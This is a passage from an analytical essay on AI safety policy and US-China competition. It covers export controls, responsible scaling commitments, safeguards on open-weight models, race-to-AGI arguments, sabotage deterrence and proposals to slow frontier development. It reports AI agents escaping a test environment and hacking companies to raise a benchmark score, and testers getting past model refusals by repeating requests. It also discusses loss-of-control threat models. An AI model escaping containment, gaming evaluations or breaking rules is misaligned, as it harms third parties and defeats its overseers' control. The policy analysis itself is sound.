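Sacks also blamed the companies' own safeguards. According to Fortune, he complained of "woke lobotomized models" and accused Anthropic of making the country less competitive. He had a better point here, since safeguards can drive customers away. When hackers attacked Hugging Face that month, the company tried to defend itself with commercial AI tools, but their guardrails blocked the work, so it used a Chinese model instead, according to Duncan's *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*. Incidents like this give American companies a commercial reason to loosen their filters, though this one doesn't show that any of them did.

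### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals inside the United States, among them Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It began restoring access on 1 July.

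The government's letter did not explain the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also do. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account.

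Another theory about the order, which Froman reports in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, is that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access without White House permission. Others saw the order as a new stage in Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, which began when the company tried to limit military use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

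China may have been part of the reason for the June order. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) connects the stricter oversight with fears that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere would misuse advanced models. If that was the motive, the rivalry, which had helped delay a voluntary review in May, led to a far harsher restriction in June. But the order was probably not aimed mainly at China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called it "baffling" because the administration was cutting off close allies while loosening controls on chip sales to China.

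It is also unclear how much safety the government gained. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with officials on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first released the model only to vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Center for American Progress describes the result as de facto licensing.

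By August, the US government had more control over new frontier models than a year earlier, despite the warnings about China. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government had published no criteria for its decisions and intended to keep its review framework secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviews catch dangerous abilities.

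The withdrawal may even have reduced safety abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited it as a reason never to depend on one option. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes (*The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). If customers switched to an open-weight model, its developer couldn't enforce the model's safeguards.

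### Which competitors did Anthropic mean?

Anthropic has had a *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, since September 2023. In early versions, the company set out capability levels and the protections each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level for which it didn't have adequate protections, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

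Anthropic (2026) dropped that promise in version 3.0, released on 24 February. Its main justification was a collective action problem, in that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that stops alone falls behind without making the world much safer. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in the policy that if a careful company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and the July revision kept it.

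Anthropic, a leading company, weakened a safety promise and gave competition as the reason. But neither Kaplan's remark nor the policy passage mentions China. Anthropic's closest competitors were American, and its reasoning would apply just as well if OpenAI and Google were the only other developers.

But Anthropic was also thinking about China. Abiri notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. If a law had bound every American developer to the same promise, Anthropic could still have worried about Chinese developers, but a lead of about six months over them would have given it more time to pause.

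Dropping the promise did not lead to a hasty release, as Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release six weeks later. But holding back a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work on it, and the old promise had also covered development. According to the commentator scaling01, Anthropic's staff gained access to Mythos Preview the day the new policy came out. If the model would have triggered a pause under the old rules, the change mattered immediately, but there is no public evidence that it would have.

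Google's change of weapons policy is more directly linked to rivalry between states. In February 2025 the company dropped a 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. Google also stood to gain military contracts, so geopolitics may not have been its main reason. And the pledge concerned what customers could do with Google's AI, not how models were tested for dangerous behaviour.

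### Safeguards on Chinese models

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. This does not show that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones, because the testers had turned off the safeguards surrounding the American models to measure their full ability. Those safeguards are on in the public versions. To compare safeguards, testers would have to give the same harmful requests to the versions of both sides' models that ordinary users get.

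UK AISI found that safeguards hardly affected its hacking tests of two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code), but the testers got around this by repeating the request a few times.

The developer of a closed model has several ways to prevent misuse:

- **Refusal training** teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests.
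- **Classifiers**, which are separate programs, screen what users ask and what the model answers.
- **Monitoring** reveals suspicious patterns across many conversations, so the developer can ban the users responsible.
- **Withdrawal** takes a model away from everyone, as happened with Fable 5.

Only refusal training comes with a downloaded file of weights, and a user can often reverse it with further training. The other three safeguards depend on controlling access to the model. An open-weight developer can use them in its own app, but it can't make other people who run the weights do the same. This would be true even if the developer had tested the model as thoroughly as any American company.

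DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. The company rated the model alone as moderately safe, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and considerably safer with DeepSeek's external risk-control system added. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights without a similar system gets the less safe version. The paper also shows that at least one leading Chinese developer publishes safety results, though a company's tests of its own model are weaker evidence than independent tests.

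Competition probably makes Chinese models harder to control, because it encourages developers that are behind the frontier to publish their weights. But Chinese companies also compete with each other for users. Publishing weights also has safety benefits, since outside researchers can examine them and defenders can use them, as Hugging Face did. UK AISI stresses that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If open models catch up faster than defenders can fix their systems, publishing weights becomes more dangerous, even if each developer's safety work stays the same.

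### China's safety institute and its rules

In February 2025, a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that it is a network of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister.

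CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it did not test frontier models itself as of June 2025, but several of its members did, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of these tests look for content that could damage China's image, while others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

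International competition may have helped create CnAISDA. Chinese scientists had worried about advanced AI since the late 2010s, but the institute took shape after Britain and the United States had founded their own. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed it largely because it wanted a place in global discussions. A desire for status can therefore lead a country to copy its rival's safety institutions, although an institute founded for that reason may have little influence over domestic companies.

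Competition also seems to have discouraged stricter rules. Singer and colleagues describe CnAISDA as a way for China to take part in safety discussions without imposing binding requirements that could make its developers less competitive. Abiri sees a similar motive in China's decision to soften its generative AI rules in 2023, but says the evidence is more circumstantial than in the American case because the Chinese government does not debate its policies in open hearings. Many of the duties regulators dropped, such as ensuring that training data were truthful, had little to do with catastrophic risk.

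Chinese rules are stricter than American ones in one respect. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to pass a government security assessment first, while American review remains officially voluntary. But the Chinese assessment is mostly about political and other forbidden content, and a model that would help with a cyberattack can still pass. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for more monitoring of AI risks and stronger supervision, but it doesn't specify any test of dangerous abilities that a frontier model must pass.

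### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons.

"Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. The fifth-ranked risk, false information, scored 3.44, so the order at the top means very little. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions, and about 7% if they took practical, affordable ones. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100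 billion, and such a loss is far less severe than the disasters in most race models.

The fall of about ten percentage points was one of the largest in the study. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether the experts considered competitive pressure relatively easy to reduce or whether the estimate just had more room to fall because it started high.

The experts ranked competition lower when asked to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and competitive dynamics was not in the top five. This may be partly because experts had scored severity only for risks in their own field but could pick their top three from the whole list.

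The study is good evidence that specialists take race dynamics seriously, but it can't show how competition has already affected safety. Its definition covers races between companies as well as states, so an expert worried only about OpenAI and Google could have given the same answer as one worried about the US and China.

### How strong is the causal evidence?

The order of events in 2026 also suggests that American officials responded more to what the newest models could do than to how close China was. If Chinese progress were the main influence on American safety policy, oversight should have weakened after Chinese successes. But the White House was still going ahead with its review framework in August, less than a month after Kimi K3 made one of the strongest Chinese showings so far. The biggest increase in American oversight followed Mythos Preview, an American model. These are only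 a handful of events, though, and American oversight might have become even stricter if nobody had been worried about China.

The evidence that competition in general weakens voluntary commitments is fairly strong, because Anthropic said so when it changed its own. The evidence that competition with China in particular has lowered safety is much weaker. The clearest case is Trump's postponement of the May order. He gave the lead over China as his reason, but the postponement's lasting effect was at most a shorter review period in a voluntary programme. For Chinese developers, the evidence is mostly inference from what the government chose not to require and from the decision to publish weights.

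The rivalry could still have had a large effect on safety inside the companies. A developer that cuts a month of testing because a rival is about to release a model has no reason to announce it. American companies would also feel that pressure from one another even without China. The public record is therefore too limited to show whether the rivalry with China has made AI less safe overall.

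## Is it safer to race ahead or to hold back?

The public record can't show whether rivalry with China has made AI less safe, but governments still have to decide how fast to go. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if the main aim of its AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Many people in Washington have the more modest goal of staying ahead of China in technology generally, and don't call for a race to AGI.

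Supporters and opponents of racing fear much the same things, above all a war, a permanent dictatorship and AI that nobody can control. Supporters think a country with a big lead is best placed to prevent them, while opponents think trying to get that lead could cause them.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing ahead in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He argues first that superintelligence could do the work of billions of scientists and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years behind. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks in 100 hours of ground fighting, while Iraq lost over 3,000.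 Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons, and that a few months might be enough if AI sharply speeds up its own development.

Aschenbrenner also argues that an authoritarian winner could, for the first time, make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup. A dictator with robot forces and AI that detects disloyalty would not have that worry. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs, makes it reckless to find out. He wants a democracy to win because democracies can notice and correct their mistakes, and he says he is not relying on American values being the right ones.

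Opponents find Aschenbrenner's argument about safety the hardest to dismiss because it starts from their own worries. He expects that developers will at some point need to stop for perhaps six months to make sure they can control their systems, or move much of their compute from capability to safety research. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead to do this, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare and would probably rush on. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a larger lead also lets the leader take more precautions.

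Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", at least in the early phase. Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country gained little by cheating and building a few more. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by cheating. He would therefore negotiate only once the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

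Racing also gained some official support in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out two further arguments for it. If AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, every year of delay would leave people sicker and poorer than they could be. Safety researchers may also need the most advanced systems, both to study and to do some of the research, so slowing AI down could slow safety research.

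*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is the long approach to AGI, when no government knows what its rivals can do and each may assume the worst. Getting through that period quickly would leave less time for miscalculation, and AGI might then help leaders foresee how a crisis could escalate. But she wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, and her argument depends on their being able to follow one another's progress, so it does not support a secret crash programme.

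### How much lead is there to spend?

Aschenbrenner's safety plan needs a longer lead than the United States seems to have. He gives two years as an example of a healthy lead, but judging by public models, the actual lead is about six months. One safety delay of the length he describes would use up that entire lead if Chinese developers kept going.

Speed hasn't lengthened the American lead either, although American companies have competed hard with one another since ChatGPT appeared. Aschenbrenner's warning about security is a reasonable answer to this. He said Chinese spies could easily steal the laboratories' methods or the models themselves, and he wanted the laboratories locked down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that security is weak. People generally put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level means resisting the best-resourced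 states. Without better security, faster American development could speed up China's too. The lead could still be longer than it looks because of unreleased models and the American advantage in chips.

Some of his forecasts about China look too pessimistic from an American point of view. He expected the largest training sites to be limited more by electricity, where China has the advantage, than by chips. So far, chips have been the tighter limit. This makes a long American lead more plausible than he thought, but it also makes it less urgent to race ahead.

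Aschenbrenner's political forecasts are shakier. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls don't fit the security response he expected. Rendall and colleagues add that a lead helps safety only if the leader chooses to use the extra time to make AI safer, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control. The government's reviews of new models in 2026 suggest some concern, but even the June order against Anthropic only restricted access to finished models, and nobody has yet seen a government give up months of a lead for safety.

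### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that, if both are true, a race is likely to destroy what it is meant to protect.

They begin with war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have good reason to attack the project first, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

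- **China doesn't realise what is at stake.** But then China isn't racing, and the United States has no need to.
- **The United States keeps its progress secret.** A project of this size would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- **China thinks it can win.** It might then prefer racing to attacking, but the race would be so close that neither side would have time for safety.

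Better security protects the American lead by preventing China from stealing research to keep up, but it also gives China more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But rapid progress leaves researchers less time to work out how to control each new system. A system able to defeat every army in the world could destroy its owner if it stopped obeying.

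The third danger arises if the US succeeds. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. Aschenbrenner hopes the US constitution's checks and balances would hold. Katzke and Futerman doubt that these checks could restrain so much power, especially after a fast, secret race.

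This is a strong reply to anyone who fully accepts both assumptions. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but not overwhelming advantages. An American government with that view could still want to be first, and China would have much less reason to risk a war to stop it. The argument also treats an attack on American data centres as a rational gamble for one nuclear-armed country facing another, which is far from obvious.

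### What kind of dilemma is it?

People who favor racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman instead call it a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race.

The table shows what one side gets in each case. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote the first row to represent the racers' view and the second to represent their own. The numbers only show the order of preference within each row, so they can't be compared between rows.

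| | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, racing is better whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. In the last row, the choice depends on how likely the rival is to hold back. If that probability is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect ways of checking on a rival could be enough. But the threshold depends heavily on the value of 10 assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were only 3, each side would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back.

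Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum overstate how far their payoffs favour restraint. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because racing alone is worth no more than mutual restraint. Yet on their numbers, racing is better than holding back if the rival races, and no worse if the rival holds back. Their case therefore also depends on a country being able to influence its rival. If it races, the rival sees more reason to race too.

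By their numbers, racing is worth 3 minus twice the chance that the rival races, and holding back is worth 3 minus three times that chance. Holding back is therefore better only if it makes the rival more than a third less likely to race. If American racing made China 90% likely to race, American restraint would have to lower that chance to below 60%.

Beijing's reactions to ChatGPT and to the chip controls suggest that American actions can influence Chinese policy. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. But in these cases China was reacting to American advances and pressure, and how it would respond to American restraint is much less clear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless.

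Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad whether or not China keeps control, so it builds first. They propose reducing the 20% through an agreement that both countries can verify. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

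### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of a race. The first is that the United States might lose, perhaps to a competitor it had provoked by racing.

The second danger is war, which they discuss more cautiously than Katzke and Futerman do. States have sometimes started preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming too strong. But superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and political leaders may dismiss warnings about it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over apparently harmless research.

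Rendall and colleagues still think it could happen. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent an unfavourable shift in power. A government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the risk, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

Aschenbrenner doesn't deny any of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first when superintelligence is close, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. But he would make the offer when the United States was clearly about to win, which is when China would have the most reason to attack and the least reason to trust American promises.

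The third danger is that humans lose control of AI. A race would make this more likely, partly by making safety research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, safety research raises the level of AI that a developer can handle safely, while other research raises the level of the AI it has. Tests can show when a developer's AI is about to exceed the safe level, but this doesn't help if the developer won't stop. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to work with, as advocates of racing say, but they also need enough time to study them.

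Technical research wouldn't be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, and making it obey its developers prevents only one. Somebody could use obedient AI to seize power, a rival could start a preventive war, or repeated disruptions could wear society down until it collapsed. People might also hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors did. Faster AI might help with some of these problems, but a race leaves too little time to pass laws and ease tensions between countries.

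### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Both Aschenbrenner's case and the Manhattan Trap depend on superintelligence being able to defeat a nuclear-armed country. James Fearon disputes this in Kreps and colleagues' collection. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny, yet its weapons make it too dangerous to invade. An AI-powered economic boom would therefore not allow one nuclear power to conquer another.

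To change that, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys all of the enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon considers both unlikely. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, without a rehearsal under real conditions. The other side could add decoys or cut its command systems off from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, it could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities in advance. Some obstacles would remain however intelligent the AI was. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two plans, no computer can know the result beforehand.

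If Fearon is right, coming second is much less frightening, and there is less reason to race or attack. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, which the United States and China both want to prevent.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find ways around nuclear deterrence, such as using swarms of mouse-sized drones to sabotage weapons. Rendall and colleagues take no firm position on whether such methods would work, but they compare people guessing at a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but Fearon's strongest points concern testing, hidden information and the time it takes to build things, which would limit even a very intelligent attacker. His argument seems more convincing for the first months or years after a breakthrough, when most of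 the new weapons would still be designs, than for the distant future.

This reassurance has two limits. First, Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might still strike. Second, the nuclear weapons that deter other governments probably would not deter a superintelligence that had escaped control. Fearon says he has no considered view on that danger.

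### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposes another way to avoid a race. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country would make clear that it will disable any rival project to build superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Because every country would expect its rivals to do this, none would try to build superintelligence.

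Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study, because it could buy time even between countries that don't trust each other. They also see serious weaknesses:

1. **It wears off.** Better algorithms and chips will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, and then there will be no obvious target.
2. **It could escalate.** If companies learn to resist spies and hackers, missiles are the only threat left. A government might also fire them at the wrong data centre because it had misjudged what was inside.
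3. **Everyone has to believe in it.** Each government must be convinced that its rivals consider superintelligence dangerous enough to attack over. One that isn't convinced may simply go ahead.
4. **It may shape the AI badly.** Countries would want systems that are good at defeating rivals, which could encourage AI to seek power.

The history of cyberattacks is not encouraging either, since few have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between countries with strong hackers. Covert sabotage is also hard to trace, as Mueller notes, so a country may not know whom to retaliate against.

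Several others have criticised the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a commentary on the proposal by Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr among the reasons to think MAIM may be unstable.

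An important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly invisible from outside. Under MAIM, governments would have to agree on when a rival has gone too far, although experts can't agree on how capable today's models are. MAIM might still discourage the most visible projects, such as a single giant data centre.

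### Where the sides differ: an illustration

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. All the inputs here are invented. Count a safe win for one's own country as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's safe win as v. If w is the chance of winning and r the risk of a catastrophe, whoever wins, then

value = (1 − r)(w + (1 − w)v).

Suppose a rival's win is bad but much better than a catastrophe, so v is 0.2 on a scale where a catastrophe is 0 and the country's own win is 1. If the country races, it runs a 20% risk of catastrophe and, if it avoids one, has an 80% chance of winning. The expected value of racing is then 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or about 0.67. Holding back cuts the risk to 10% but also lowers the chance of winning to 50%, which gives 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.54. Racing is better with these numbers, but if it carried a 40% risk, its value would drop to 0.50 and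 holding back would be better.

| Choice | w | r | v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Hold back | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Race at a higher risk | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Race, with a rival's win less bad | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| Hold back, with a rival's win less bad | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Hold back, and the rival does too | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.76 |

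If we change one input at a time and keep the others as in the first two rows, holding back becomes better when the risk of racing is above about 36%, when a rival's win is worth more than about 0.66, or when holding back still leaves at least a 69% chance of winning.

Most of the arguments above are about one of these numbers. Aschenbrenner thinks v is very low and that racing can reduce r, because a country with a long lead can slow down later. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect one country to dominate and people who expect human extinction largely agree about how fast AI will progress but disagree about whether anyone could control it, so their dispute is mostly over r. Fearon's argument implies a higher v, since a country with a secure nuclear deterrent could lose the race and remain independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing adds less to w than racers expect,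 because rivals can steal, sabotage or speed up too.

The threat to democracy that Katzke and Futerman describe makes winning worth less than 1 in the formula. If a win is worth 0.7 however the country gets it, racing comes to 0.48 and holding back to about 0.41, so racing is still better. But if only a hurried, secret race does this damage, and a careful winner still gets the full 1, holding back is better by 0.54 to 0.48. The choice therefore depends on how much less a win is worth after racing than after holding back.

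The formula leaves out a great deal. It treats a catastrophe as equally likely whoever wins, and it treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. The last row of the table shows why the rival's behaviour matters. If both countries slow down, the leader can keep its advantage while the risk falls, which is better than racing alone at the original risk. But if the rival carries on at full speed, holding back may reduce the risk very little. With w at 0.5 and r still at 0.2, the value of holding back is only 0.48.

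### Which numbers have evidence behind them?

The best evidence concerns w, the chance of winning. The American lead in test scores and chips supports the view that the United States is more likely than China to reach AGI first. We can't turn that lead into a specific probability, such as 80%, because nobody knows what AGI will require or whether a lead on today's tests will last until someone builds it. The lead also doesn't show whether being first would bring lasting power.

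The risk of catastrophe, r, is mostly a guess. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043. That is a forecast of how AI will behave, not of how often such behaviour would end in disaster. Rendall and colleagues also cite firmer evidence that the problem is real, from incidents in 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to restrain them. But we can't tell from these incidents whether r is 2% or 40%.

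To choose between racing and holding back, we also need to know how much racing adds to the risk, and the evidence on that is even thinner. Miles Brundage, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, reports that outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He thinks competition and better testing procedures each explain part of the change. The closest we have to an estimate of what restraint could achieve is from Saeri and colleagues' study, in which experts thought new precautions could more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competitive pressure. But the study compares different levels of precaution and doesn't test whether slower development would reduce the risk.

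The worth of a rival's win, v, is partly a value judgement, so evidence alone can't settle it. Two people can agree on everything China's government has done and still disagree about how a world under its influence would compare with the alternatives. Estimating v also requires uncertain forecasts about whether the winner could impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival and whether China's leaders would want to.

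The 50% in the second row, the chance of winning after holding back, may be the least studied number. It could be close to 80% if China also slowed down, or if Chinese developers depend so much on following American ones that they would slow down anyway. It could be well below 50% if they kept going at full speed and a few months proved decisive.

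## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

A country loses more by slowing down if it waits longer or stops more work. The open letter of March 2023 asked developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a much shorter delay, in which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Critics of both proposals argued that China would not slow down, that it would catch up, and that a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

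### From a pause to a speed limit

The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4. No Chinese developer had one, so Chinese companies could have complied and spent the six months catching up. Senator Mike Rounds warned at the time that rivals would leap ahead, while Toner, Xiao and Ding thought China was too far behind to benefit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason why a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

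The debate changed in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation might help China, but he now said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

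A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including one from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary. The letter did not ask anyone to do so yet.

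Amodei went further in his September essay and called for a slower pace now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a swarm of agents like OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. Under his three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits with their governments' help, and those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

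Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump and repeated the 2023 objection that a slowdown would help China.

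### The November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and rules on the pace of the frontier as a whole. But Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

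Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that, under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and researchers could keep working with older models. Under the fifth element, an agency would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't say where those thresholds should be.

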